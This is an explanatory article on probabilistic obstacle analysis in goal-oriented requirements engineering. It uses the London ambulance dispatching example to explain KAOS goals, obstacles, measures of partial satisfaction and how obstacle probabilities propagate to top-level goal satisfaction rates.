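# Probabilistic obstacle analysis and partly satisfied goals in goal models

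## What are goal models and obstacles?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that determines a system's purposes, the services it must offer and the constraints it must respect. In the goal-oriented approach, engineers write the purposes down as goals and break each goal into smaller ones until one person, device or program can be responsible for each of the smallest goals. The resulting graph is a goal model. In obstacle analysis, engineers go through the graph and identify what could make each goal fail. Both techniques originally used pass/fail reasoning. From 2004 on, Emmanuel Letier, Axel van Lamsweerde and Antoine Cailliau added probabilities, so that engineers could also use a model to estimate how often a system will meet a high-level goal and which obstacles reduce that rate most.

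Probabilistic obstacle analysis extends a method named KAOS, which van Lamsweerde expands as "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*. In KAOS, a "system" includes both the new software and the people, vehicles, sensors and older programs it will have to work with. A goal is a statement of what all of them together should achieve.

### One example: sending an ambulance

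The usual example in this literature is ambulance dispatching. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the goals of the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatching system, which had failed badly twice in the autumn of 1992. Later papers kept using the same material.

The top goal is for an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes of an incident being reported. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, split this goal at a milestone, the moment when the dispatchers allocate a particular vehicle. They allow one minute from the report to the allocation and 13 minutes from the allocation to the arrival. They split the 13 minutes again at the moment when the ambulance is mobilised, meaning manned and bound for the incident, allowing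 two minutes for mobilisation and 11 for the drive. They then divide mobilisation into two cases, since an allocated ambulance may be out on the road or parked at its station.

Each of these splits is an AND-refinement, which means the parent goal depends on all of its subgoals. In a good AND-refinement, meeting every subgoal is enough to meet the parent (completeness), the subgoals don't contradict one another (consistency), and none of them is superfluous (minimality). The time limits here satisfy completeness because one minute and 13 minutes add up to the parent's 14. If the engineers had allowed 15 minutes after allocation, the system could meet both subgoals and the ambulance could still arrive late.

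A goal may also have an OR-refinement, which gives alternative ways of meeting it. For example, to allocate an ambulance, dispatchers can search the whole of London or only the division where the incident happened. London's original system worked by divisions, the one that failed in 1992 searched the whole city, and the redesigned system went back to divisions. A goal model can include both options until somebody chooses between them. Engineers extend the graph downwards by asking how a goal could be achieved, and upwards by asking why anybody wants it.

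Refinement stops at the leaf goals. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, Van Lamsweerde calls a leaf goal a "requirement" if the new software is responsible for it and an "expectation" if a person or device around the software is. Driving to the incident is an expectation because the crew is responsible for it and programmers cannot enforce it.

Besides goals, a model contains domain properties, which describe facts about the world, such as that an ambulance can serve only one incident at a time. Goals prescribe what should be true, so people can negotiate them, weaken them or rank one below another, which would make no sense for facts. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, adds an intermediate category, the domain hypothesis, which also describes the world but which the analyst only assumes to be true. His example is that a pump may not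 turn on when its internal electrical relay is broken.

### Writing goals precisely

Most KAOS goals follow one of two patterns. An Achieve goal has the form "if C, then sooner or later T", where C is the current condition and T the target, usually with a deadline. The notation comes from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states:

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene

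The diamond means "at some moment from now on", here within 14 minutes, and the double arrow means the rule holds at every moment. A Maintain goal requires a condition to persist. For example, a mobilised ambulance must stay mobilised until it reaches the scene, so it cannot be recalled halfway for another call.

Goals of both kinds are behavioural, meaning that anyone with a complete record of what happened can check whether the system met them. KAOS also has soft goals, which only express a preference for some designs over others and have no clear-cut point of success. Obstacle analysis concerns behavioural goals. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later attach percentages to these behavioural goals, so a 95% goal is not a soft goal.

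### What counts as an obstacle

First drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. Crews misread addresses, vehicles break down, radio messages vanish. Colin Potts introduced the word "obstacle" for such conditions in 1995, and three years later van Lamsweerde and Letier (1998), in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*, gave it a precise definition and built it into KAOS. In the fuller treatment of 2000, a condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if it passes two tests, where Dom stands for the known domain properties:

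1. O and Dom together imply that G fails.
2. O and Dom do not contradict each other, so O can actually occur.

Without the second test, analysts would fill their models with obstacles that cannot occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give the example of a device that must raise an alarm whenever it is running and its pressure is too low. Suppose an analyst proposes this obstacle: the alarm stays silent during start-up, and at some moment the device is both starting up and running with low pressure. Logically, this would defeat the goal. But the device is never starting up and running at the same time, so the obstacle cannot occur and the analyst has nothing to fix.

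Obstacles need not come from brainstorming. For an Achieve goal there is a short procedure that derives them, and the mobilisation goal shows how it works:

1. Negate the goal. The goal was that an allocated ambulance is mobilised within two minutes. It fails if at some moment an ambulance is allocated and then stays unmobilised for the whole two minutes.
2. Look for a necessary condition of the target among the domain properties. An ambulance is mobilised only if its crew responds. Turned around, this becomes: no response, no mobilisation.
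3. Put the missing condition in place of the missing target. The result is an obstacle: an ambulance is allocated and its crew does not respond for two minutes.

The result passes both tests, since it implies the failure of the goal by construction and can happen, for instance when the crew is away from the vehicle. Other necessary conditions give other obstacles. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde mention a vehicle that is not ready for its next mission and a breakdown in communication. They also apply the procedure to the 11-minute drive. An ambulance on the scene is not in a traffic jam, so one obstacle is a mobilised ambulance that sits in a jam for the full 11 minutes. This condition is rather narrow, because an eight-minute jam can also make an ambulance late. The procedure will find that obstacle only if somebody supplies a domain fact that covers it.

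Obstacles break down into smaller ones just as goals do. The root of an obstacle tree is the negated leaf goal, and its ends are conditions specific enough to picture as actual events. In the London model, "the mobilised ambulance does not arrive in time" covers the dispatchers cancelling or redirecting the mission, the vehicle stopping (because of a breakdown, an accident or traffic) and the vehicle heading the wrong way, perhaps because the crew does not know the district. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from leaf goals, because obstacles to a high-level goal are too vague to act on. They supply formulas for common kinds of obstacle, which they proved correct with a verification tool so that engineers need not repeat the logic. They also supply informal prompts. For instance, if somebody needs a piece of information to do a job, engineers can consider whether it may be missing,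 late, out of date or confused with something else.

A set of obstacles is complete if the absence of all of them guarantees the goal, given the domain properties. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with a case based on a real aircraft incident. The software was meant to enable reverse thrust when the aircraft was moving on the runway, and it used turning wheels as the sign of movement. The wheels may fail to turn because they are not extended, because they are blocked or because the aircraft is aquaplaning. These three obstacles are complete if the wheels always turn when none of them holds. Logic alone cannot establish that, so completeness depends on what people know about the domain and have written into the model.

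To test their method, van Lamsweerde and Letier compared the obstacles they had generated for London with what went wrong in October and November 1992. Crews had taken vehicles other than those allocated, radio messages had disappeared in blackspots, and crews had pressed status buttons in the wrong order. The generated obstacles covered these problems and many more that could have occurred but did not. This is good evidence that the method can express real failures, but weaker evidence that it can predict them, because they had built the goal graph from the same inquiry report that described the failures.

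### Identify, assess, resolve

Finding an obstacle is only useful if somebody then does something about it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier sort the possible responses, which they call resolutions, by whether they eliminate the obstacle, make it rarer or put up with it. Their richest illustration is an ambulance crew that takes a mobilisation order meant for another vehicle. Inappropriate handling of this one obstacle, they write, lay behind many of the reported failures in London. The system could

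- prevent it, with a device that keeps an ambulance from leaving the station without an order of its own;
- change the domain, by leaving the incident's address off the printed order so that only the terminal inside the right vehicle shows it (risky if terminals often break down);
- substitute another goal, and let crews decide which vehicle goes;
- reduce it, by rewarding crews who follow the orders and discouraging those who do not;
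- mitigate it, by having the crew report the swap so that the dispatchers' records stay correct.

They propose a restoration goal for the crew that does not respond, in which the software flags the unanswered allocation and somebody allocates another ambulance. Another option is to weaken a goal that was too ideal, and for a minor obstacle the right response may be to do nothing.

Every resolution adds or changes goals, and new goals have obstacles of their own, so the analysis repeats until the remaining obstacles are acceptable. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde divide the cycle into three steps: identify the obstacles, assess how likely and how serious they are, and resolve those that matter. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's diagram from 2000 shows only identification and resolution. They wrote that the choice of resolution depends on the likelihood of the obstacle, the number of goals it obstructs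 and the priority of those goals, and that the decision to stop depends on a similar judgement. However, they declared that analysis outside the scope of their paper.

### Two things the method could not do

The omission left engineers with long lists of obstacles and no systematic way to rank them. A few dozen leaf goals can easily produce a hundred obstacles, each with several possible resolutions, which is more than any project can afford to address. The 2000 paper's rule of thumb is to choose, among resolutions of similar cost, the one that deals with more obstacles. But this rule gives an obstacle that occurs once in ten years the same weight as one that occurs every night.

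Verbal scales from "unlikely" to "very likely" already existed and are useful for a quick first sort, but their ratings do not combine well. For example, assessing the failure of an ambulance's satellite navigation involves the chance that the device fails, the chance that the crew then gets lost, and the damage to the 14-minute goal. An engineer who rates these "unlikely", "likely" and "high" has no rule for deciding whether to spend money on this obstacle before the obstacle of an unresponsive crew. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde also objected that existing schemes often rated risks without tying the ratings to anything measurable in the system's surroundings, which invites subjective guesses.

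In 2013 Cailliau and van Lamsweerde wrote that no systematic techniques supported the assessment step, and Cailliau repeated the claim in 2018. Taken literally, the claim is a little strong, since his own introduction cites an earlier scheme for quantitative calculation over obstacle and goal trees. It is easier to accept his narrower complaint that it was unclear how to estimate an obstacle's likelihood precisely and how to judge its importance against the system's high-level objectives. He and van Lamsweerde proposed estimating probabilities for the most specific obstacles and carrying them up through the model.

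The other shortcoming is that KAOS, as it stood in 2000, could not express a goal that has to hold only in a given percentage of cases. According to Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, the ORCON standards for ambulance services require an ambulance on the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. KAOS could express the 14 minutes but not the 95%, because by its definition a system satisfies a behavioural goal only if the goal allows every possible behaviour of the system. A single late ambulance therefore makes the top goal false, whether the service is late once a year or every day.

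Weakening the goal is not enough to express the 95% standard. Van Lamsweerde and Letier show how to rewrite the goal that a mobilised ambulance will arrive so that it covers only ambulances that do not break down on the way. The new goal is more realistic, but it is still all or nothing, and it excuses only specific cases, whereas the 95% standard tolerates one late arrival in twenty, whatever the cause. No formula in the same logic can express that standard, because each formula is true or false of one sequence of events at a time, while 95% is a property of many sequences taken together. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore kept the goal's wording and gave it a required satisfaction rate of 0.95, which is the lowest acceptable proportion of relevant cases in which the system meets the goal.

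## What does it mean for a goal to be partly satisfied?

For a goal with a required satisfaction rate, "partly satisfied" means that the system meets the goal in some cases and misses it in others. But researchers also use the phrase when an ambulance arrives a little late, when a plan is missing one step, or when somebody expects a design to help. Many of these researchers use the same scale from 0 to 1, so a figure such as 0.8 can have at least six meanings. In his papers up to 2015, Cailliau wrote of a "required degree of satisfaction", but in his thesis he replaced "degree" with "rate" so that readers would not take it for a degree in fuzzy logic.

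The ten invented calls below show the differences on a single set of data. The time limits come from the London model, which allows 1, 2 and 11 minutes for the three stages, 14 in total.

| Call | Allocation (min) | Mobilisation (min) | Drive (min) | Total (min) | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | yes |
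| 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | yes |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 15 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 37 | 40 | no |

### Cases, closeness and subgoals

Ambulances arrived in time on eight of the ten calls, so the share of cases in which the service met the goal is 0.8. Anyone with the log can recompute this figure, but it doesn't reflect how late the other two ambulances were. One patient waited 15 minutes and the other 40, but each call counts as one miss.

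A degree within one case captures that difference. Feng-Lin Li and colleagues call the share of cases "universality" and the degree within a case "gradability", according to Cossentino, Sabatucci and Mylopoulos (2024) in *Reasoning with Partial Satisfaction in Goal Models*. For an ambulance, gradability might be the fraction of its driving time completed when the time limit runs out. After 14 minutes, the ambulance on call 9 had done 11 of its 12 minutes of driving, which gives a degree of 0.92. The one on call 10 had done 11 of 37, a degree of 0.30. If the other eight calls score 1, the average over all ten is also about 0.92, which looks better than 0.8, the share of calls that arrived on time. Engineers could instead grade each call by its minutes of delay and would get different degrees, so they first have to choose a quality variable, meaning a measurable quantity such as response time.

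Another measure is the share of subgoals achieved. Each call has three subgoals, and the service met 27 of the 30, or 0.9. Calls 8, 9 and 10 each score two out of three. But on call 8 the crew made up for a slow mobilisation with a short drive and arrived in time, so a success and a 40-minute wait get the same score. Even in a complete AND-refinement, the parent goal can be met when a subgoal is missed.

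Counting subgoals makes more sense when each part has some value of its own. Cossentino and colleagues give the example of emergency crews who must evacuate and cordon off a populated area near a fire. If the crews cannot secure the whole area, securing the schools and homes is still worth something. Cossentino and colleagues estimate the effort still needed to meet the goal in full, rather than counting the parts. This lets them compare things with no common unit, such as a kilometre of road and the light from the lamps along it. The method suits unfinished work better than a missed deadline, because once 14 minutes have passed on call 10, no amount of effort can make that ambulance arrive on time.

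### Labels for evidence

All of these measures are based on what happened. The NFR framework, which John Mylopoulos's group developed for non-functional requirements (qualities such as speed, security and ease of use), relies instead on designers' expectations. Designers use soft goals as criteria for comparing design options, and rate each option's contribution to each soft goal from "++" to "--". A procedure then carries labels up the graph to show whether each soft goal is satisficed (met well enough), denied, conflicting or undetermined.

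van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, works through an example in which a meeting scheduler has to find out when people are free. It can email them, read their electronic diaries or assume default working days. Email is good for accuracy and bad for speed, and the diaries are the other way round. When an option satisfices a subgoal on a "+" link, the parent goal receives only inconclusive support, which an analyst must turn into a proper label by hand. If a goal receives several different labels, the procedure keeps the least conclusive one. At the top of the graph, email and diaries both come out as "undetermined". Van Lamsweerde observes that labels quickly become inconclusive on the way up, and that the procedure also gives every soft goal the same importance.

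Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues began with an even simpler scheme, in which engineers mark some goals as satisfied or denied and an algorithm marks the rest. They then extended it to allow evidence both for and against the same goal. *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models* (Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2016) explains that the extended scheme replaces each goal with four statements: there is full evidence that it is satisfied, partial evidence that it is satisfied, partial evidence that it is denied, and full evidence that it is denied. Full evidence for both subgoals of an AND-refinement gives full evidence for the parent, while full evidence against either subgoal gives full evidence against the parent. Conflicting evidence about one goal does not make the rest of the model contradictory.

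Engineers normally attach such labels to a design before any calls come in. If they labelled the soft goal "fast intervention" from the ten calls, they might record partial evidence for it (eight timely arrivals) and partial evidence against it (two late ones). They could record the same labels if six arrivals were late instead of two. In the numerical version, a goal has separate values for satisfaction and denial, and the two need not add up to 1. Cailliau warns that experts may overlook this.

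### Fuzzy goals and confidence

Fuzzy logic gives a statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and was made for vague words such as "promptly". In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues applied it to requirements for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running. A requirement in their language can include operators such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS MANY AS POSSIBLE. Cailliau also describes FLAGS, a 2010 approach by Luciano Baresi and colleagues. It separates crisp goals, which a system must meet fully, from fuzzy goals, which a system can meet to a degree given by a membership function.

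For the ambulances, a membership function might give "promptly" the value 1 for any arrival up to eight minutes, falling linearly to 0 at 20 minutes. Call 5, at ten minutes, then scores 0.83, call 9 scores 0.42 and call 10 scores 0. The usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lowest value, so the statement "all ten ambulances arrived promptly" also scores 0. Mathematically, such a score is a degree within one case, but its purpose is to capture the vagueness of a word. It is not a probability, because the ambulance on call 9 is known to have taken 15 minutes, and the 0.42 measures only how well "promptly" describes that time.

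Confidence is the opposite case, in which the fact is definite but a person is unsure of it. Suppose the log had lost the arrival time for call 8 and a dispatcher was 80% sure that the ambulance had arrived on time. It either had or hadn't, and the 0.8 describes the dispatcher's knowledge. A person can also be more or less confident in an estimated satisfaction rate, in which case the rate and the confidence are separate numbers. Li's group has a related measure, social agreement, which is the percentage of stakeholders who think a system satisfies its goal. If four out of five managers are content with the ten calls, social agreement is also 0.8.

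Even specialists mix these meanings. In the quantitative half of the same paper, van Lamsweerde defines a score of X as an estimate that the option satisfies the soft goal in X% of cases. One of his soft goals is to bother participants as little as possible, with an ideal of zero interactions and a limit of four. Email needs two on average. His formula divides the distance from the ideal by the limit and subtracts the result from 1, so email scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. But if every participant had exactly two interactions, nobody would exceed the limit and the share of satisfied cases would be 1, so the 0.5 must measure closeness to the ideal. His score of 0.9 for accurate dates is a share, because nine in ten of the half-days that a participant reports as free turn out to be free. He then combines both scores in one weighted total.

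### What does "satisfied at 0.7" mean?

Replacing labels with numbers is an obvious way to make them more informative. In *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering* (2004), Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrated this technique with the ambulance case and explained why they distrusted it. They imagine two designs. Design A scores 0.1 for fast call taking, 0.7 for fast allocation, 0.5 for accurate allocation and 0.3 for ambulance availability. Design B scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, in the same order. The parent goal, fast intervention, depends on fast mobilisation with a weight of 3 and on mobilising an ambulance close to the incident with a weight of 5.

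To complete the calculation, suppose that the first two scores determine fast mobilisation, the last two determine close mobilisation, and the scores within each pair have equal weight. Design A then reaches 0.40 and design B 0.53, so B is the better choice. If fast allocation instead has nine times the weight of fast call taking, A rises to 0.49 and B drops to 0.44, so A becomes the better choice. Choosing between the designs therefore requires knowing which weights are right.

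Letier and van Lamsweerde find no physical interpretation for satisfying fast intervention at degree 0.7. They also ask where such numbers come from. The usual answer is that stakeholders supply them, preferably by comparing goals two at a time. Pairwise comparison is suitable because the weights in a weighted average are exchange rates between criteria, and analysts can at least check whether a person's comparisons are consistent. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and even once the system is running, it is hard to test whether the weights really were 3 and 5. By contrast, people can measure the percentage of incidents that an ambulance reaches within 14 minutes.

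Supporters of labels and fuzzy goals have pointed out, though not in direct reply to this objection, that labels take little time or effort at a stage when there is nothing to measure yet. Van Lamsweerde agrees, but he doubts that labels can support decisions that need accurate arguments. He proposes giving each soft goal a fit criterion. "Convenient schedule", for example, becomes a requirement that the dates suit at least 90% of the invited participants. The labels then serve as a first draft, and people can measure the goal by counting participants.

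The two-sided labels also preserve information that a single probability loses. A figure of 0.5 might reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all, and a designer would want to know which. Giorgini, Nicchiarelli and colleagues (2003) present tolerance of incomplete and possibly inconsistent goals as an advantage of goal models. They also prove that their algorithms are sound and complete, meaning that they derive all and only the labels that follow from the stated rules. Sebastiani, Giorgini and Mylopoulos later ran the reasoning backwards, searching for leaf labels that would produce a wanted result higher up. The 2003 proofs show that the propagation is not arbitrary, but they don't justify the entered labels or the contribution links. Cailliau objects that the meaning of those links is unclear until the goals are defined in terms of behaviours.

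The fuzzy approach gives scores a clearer meaning, provided that the membership function is defined over something measurable. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2010) claim that fuzzy logic allows a rigorous treatment of requirements that include uncertainty. On the curve for "promptly", a score of 0.42 means an arrival after 15 minutes, which anyone with a watch can confirm. Nobody can confirm by observation that the curve itself is right, but it expresses how much people mind a delay, and the natural way to find that out is to ask them. A system that adapts while running also has to react to individual cases, and its closeness to the goal in the current case may be more useful for this than a rate over thousands of cases.

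Two calculations can each apply their weights consistently and still rank designs in opposite orders, as happened with designs A and B. This limits a last defence of such scores, that a comparison needs them to be consistent but not accurate. Van Lamsweerde makes a similar argument about his own weighted tables, although he adds that the scores should rest on measurable facts.

On balance, the objection is hard to answer for numerical weights. It is weaker against plain labels, which claim no precision, and against fuzzy curves over a measured quantity. None of these can replace a rate when the standard is a rate, as it is for ambulances. Researchers close to the NFR tradition have also seen a need for probabilities. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Uncertainty in Goal Models*, Liaskos, Khan and Mylopoulos complain that methods for choosing among alternatives often assume that every attempted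 task succeeds.

### The 2013 definition: a share of behaviours

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde opted for the share of cases and in 2013 defined it over behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible sequence of system states. For a goal of the form "if C, then T":

satisfaction rate = (number of possible behaviours that satisfy both C and T) ÷ (number of possible behaviours that satisfy C)

Here T includes any time limit. In the paper's example, dispatchers allocate an ambulance in four possible behaviours, and the crew mobilises it in three of them, so the mobilisation goal's satisfaction rate is 0.75.

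The denominator leaves out every behaviour in which C never arises. In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a night without emergencies satisfies the ambulance goal. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde call such satisfaction vacuous and exclude it. Suppose the ten calls came in ten different half-hours out of a hundred. If analysts counted the 90 quiet half-hours as successes, the rate would be 98 out of 100, and a service that was late for one patient in five would pass a 95% standard. The rate would also rise if emergencies became rarer, even if the same share of ambulances arrived late.

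The fraction also has a weakness, because it counts all possible behaviours equally even though the ambulance is less likely to lose a wheel than to arrive without trouble. This hardly matters for a log of past calls, where common events appear more often. But a plain count of imagined futures is misleading unless they are all equally likely.

### The 2018 definition: the worst state

In his thesis, Cailliau replaced the count with probabilities from a Markov chain, a model that lists a system's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. In his example, a water pump that is on has a probability of 0.7 of being off at the next step and 0.3 of staying on. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the path.

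For any state s, the state probability Pₛ(C → T) is then the chance that the system, starting from s, will behave as the goal requires. Cailliau defines the satisfaction rate of the goal G as the lowest of these:

P(G) = minimum of Pₛ(C → T) over all possible states s

His example is a pool for spent nuclear fuel, where the goal is to raise an alarm within five minutes whenever the water is low. The system has three states, in which the chances of meeting the goal are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The satisfaction rate is the lowest of these, 0.1, rather than the average, 0.2, because operators who find the system in its worst state get no benefit from the better ones.

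Cailliau uses the lowest state probability out of caution. Regulations and standards set minimum thresholds, and if the lowest state probability meets the threshold, every other state's does too. Unlike the minimum, an average requires estimates of how much time a system will spend in each state, and he points out that these may be very hard to make while people are still writing the requirements. For obstacles he uses the highest state probability instead, so an obstacle with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three states has a rate of 0.9. The two definitions are consistent because, if an obstacle is exactly the failure of a goal, its highest probability is 1 minus the goal's lowest.

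Vacuous cases need no special treatment. In a state where nobody has reported an incident, the "if" part is false, so the state probability is 1 and cannot lower the minimum.

For an ambulance service, changing from a share to a minimum can change whether the standard is met. Suppose 970 of 1,000 calls come by day and 30 by night. Ambulances arrive in time for 941 of the day calls but only ten of the night calls, because the night shift has too few crews. The overall share is 951 out of 1,000, just above the 95% standard. If "day" and "night" were the only two states, the 2018 definition would give a rate of 0.33. The overall share barely reflects the poor night service, whereas the minimum depends only on the night rate. It would still be 0.33 if only three calls a year came at night and one was reached in time, and a planner who saw only the minimum would not notice if the day service fell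 to 50%.

### The same goal in probabilistic logic

PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, can express a goal with a required satisfaction rate in a single formula. It adds an operator P≥p, which is true in a given state if the chance that the system will behave as described from that state onwards is at least p. Letier and van Lamsweerde had already used PCTL for the ambulance goal in 2004. In simplified form it reads:

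IncidentReported ⇒ P≥0.95 [ ◊≤14min AmbulanceOnScene ]

The double arrow still means that the rule holds at every moment, so in every state in which somebody reports an incident, the chance of an ambulance arriving within 14 minutes must be at least 0.95. This is stricter than a standard of "95% of cases", which the service with the poor night shift meets even though it fails the formula. The 2018 definition gives the number to check against the formula, since the system satisfies the formula exactly when the lowest probability across these states is at least 0.95. The 2013 fraction is closer to the wording of the standard.

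A probabilistic model checker can test such a formula automatically, but it needs a detailed model of the service and its surroundings, with a probability for every transition. Letier and van Lamsweerde knew of no systematic way to build these models and did not use the PCTL formulas to calculate their results.

### Why Maintain goals drop to zero

Taking the minimum is a particular problem for Maintain goals, which require a condition to persist. In its basic form, the goal "the water level stays above LOW" applies to each state separately, and a state either meets it or doesn't, so each state probability is 1 or 0. One possible state with low water makes the satisfaction rate 0, even if the system enters it for only a minute every ten years. Cailliau notes that the rate of a Maintain goal will often be 0 for this reason, and that the goal then needs relaxing.

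He solves this by adding a time limit, so that the new goal requires the water level to stay above LOW for 30 minutes from any starting state. Whether a state satisfies the goal now depends on what happens next, so the state probabilities can lie between 0 and 1. The probability might be 0.99 from a full pool and 0.6 from a pool just above LOW.

However, if the goal is read strictly, the time limit alone is not enough. If the water is already low, the goal fails at the start of the 30 minutes, so that state still contributes a 0. The goal also needs a condition that excludes such states: if the water is above LOW now, it stays above LOW for the next 30 minutes. With the two probabilities above, the satisfaction rate would then be 0.6. Raising the level after it has fallen would need a separate Achieve goal.

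## How do obstacle probabilities become an estimate for a top-level goal?

While engineers are still writing the requirements, they have no log of calls to count, so they have to predict how often the system will meet its goals. *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis*, a 2012 conference paper by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, presents a way to calculate this, and their 2013 paper is a longer version of the same work. The method computes a satisfaction rate for each goal, which engineers can compare with the required rate.

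Engineers first combine their estimates for the leaf obstacles into the probability of the root obstacle, which is the failure of one leaf goal. They then turn that probability into a satisfaction rate for the leaf goal, and finally combine the rates of all the leaf goals into a rate for the top goal. The main example concerns the leaf goal that a mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes. Its obstacle tree is small:

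- The mobilised ambulance does not arrive within 11 minutes, because
  - it gets lost, which takes both
    - an unfamiliar area (20% of mobilised ambulances) and
    - a broken GPS device (10%);
  - or it gets stuck in a traffic jam (2%);
  - or it breaks down (0.5%).

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde assume these percentages for the sake of the example. Where real ones would come from is a separate problem.

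### From leaf obstacles to the root obstacle

Some obstacles occur only when several smaller ones coincide. For an obstacle O that needs both SO₁ and SO₂, the rule is

P(O) = P(SO₁) × P(SO₂) × P(O | SO₁, SO₂)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the chance that O really occurs when both of the smaller obstacles are present. In the example, 95% of ambulances in an unfamiliar area with a broken GPS get lost:

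P(lost) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

Out of 1,000 mobilised ambulances, 200 go to an unfamiliar area, 20 of those have a broken GPS, and 19 of the 20 get lost. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.1 assumes that GPS devices fail equally often in familiar and unfamiliar areas. The rule also leaves out crews who get lost with a working GPS or in streets they know. If that happens often enough to matter, engineers have to add another branch to the tree.

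For obstacles that can each do the damage alone, adding up the probabilities would count an ambulance twice if it got lost and then broke down. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore calculate the chance that none of the obstacles does any damage and subtract it from 1:

P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(SO₁) × P(O | SO₁)) × (1 − P(SO₂) × P(O | SO₂)) × …

They assume that 99% of lost ambulances, 98% of those stuck in traffic and all of those that break down miss the 11 minutes. Getting lost therefore makes an ambulance late with a probability of 0.01881, a traffic jam with 0.0196 and a breakdown with 0.005. Subtracting each of these from 1 and multiplying the results gives the chance that none of them makes the ambulance late:

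P(not late) = 0.98119 × 0.9804 × 0.995 = 0.9571

So 4.29% of mobilised ambulances arrive late. Adding the probabilities would have given 4.34%, which is close because two of these problems rarely affect the same ambulance.

The factors of 95%, 99% and 98% required a change to the definition of an obstacle. In 2000, a condition counted as an obstacle only if it logically implied the failure of the goal, but now it only needs a nonzero chance of making the goal fail. Engineers therefore no longer have to limit the traffic obstacle to jams that last the full 11 minutes. They can use the broader condition "stuck in a traffic jam", because the 98% accounts for the few ambulances that get through in time. However, they have to estimate one more number at each such link.

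### From the root obstacle to the leaf goal

The next rule has the same form. For a leaf goal LG with a root obstacle RO,

P(LG) = 1 − P(RO) × P(LG fails | RO)

The root obstacle is the negation of the goal, so the last factor is 1 and the goal's satisfaction rate is 1 − 0.0429 = 0.957. This means a mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes in 95.7% of cases.

The last factor, P(LG fails | O), matters more when engineers attach several obstacles directly to a goal. If 4% of crews miss the first radio call but half of them still mobilise within two minutes, this obstacle lowers the probability of meeting the mobilisation goal by two percentage points instead of four. With several obstacles, the goal is met when none of them causes it to fail, so engineers calculate 1 − P(O) × P(LG fails | O) for each obstacle and multiply the results.

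Subtracting an obstacle's probability from 1 can give the wrong rate for a goal, because the 2013 paper defines the two with different denominators. A goal's rate is a share of the behaviours in which its "if" part is true, such as those in which somebody mobilises an ambulance, while an obstacle's probability is a share of all possible behaviours. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 behaviours include a mobilised ambulance, and that 50 of those ambulances are late. The obstacle's probability is then 0.05, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.95, although only 450 of the 500 ambulances, or 0.90, are on time. The earlier example avoids this error because all its percentages are shares of mobilised ambulances. Obstacle frequencies taken from real records need the same denominator as the goal's rate.

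### From leaf goals to the top goal

The third stage is more complicated, since a parent goal can depend on its subgoals in different ways. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde start with a general rule for a goal G with subgoals SG₁ and SG₂:

P(G) = P(both met) + P(only SG₁ met) × P(G | only SG₁ met) + P(only SG₂ met) × P(G | only SG₂ met)

The first term has no extra factor because the AND-refinement is complete. The case where both subgoals fail has no term because the parent's chance of being met is assumed to be zero there. If the subgoals are independent, the chance that both are met is P(SG₁) × P(SG₂), and the chance that only SG₁ is met is P(SG₁) × (1 − P(SG₂)).

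What remains is to decide how much each subgoal is worth without the other. The ambulance model contains three kinds of refinement, which differ only in these two values:

| Refinement | P(G \| only SG₁ met) | P(G \| only SG₂ met) | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 0 | 0 | P(SG₁) × P(SG₂) |
| Two cases | P(case 1) | 1 − P(case 1) | P(case 1) × P(SG₁) + (1 − P(case 1)) × P(SG₂) |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 − (1 − P(SG₁)) × (1 − P(SG₂)) |

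In a milestone refinement, the second step starts where the first ends, so the parent goal is satisfied only if both steps succeed. In a case refinement, only one subgoal applies on each occasion, so the parent's satisfaction rate is the average of the subgoals' rates, weighted by how often each case arises.

The third row describes redundancy. When an ambulance is waiting at its station, the dispatchers mobilise it by both fax and phone, and either message is enough. This is an AND-refinement because OR-refinements are for alternative designs. It isn't minimal, since each subgoal can satisfy the parent goal alone. The 2012 paper described the refinement as minimal and included a third subgoal linking the two messages to mobilisation, while the 2013 version describes it only as complete and consistent.

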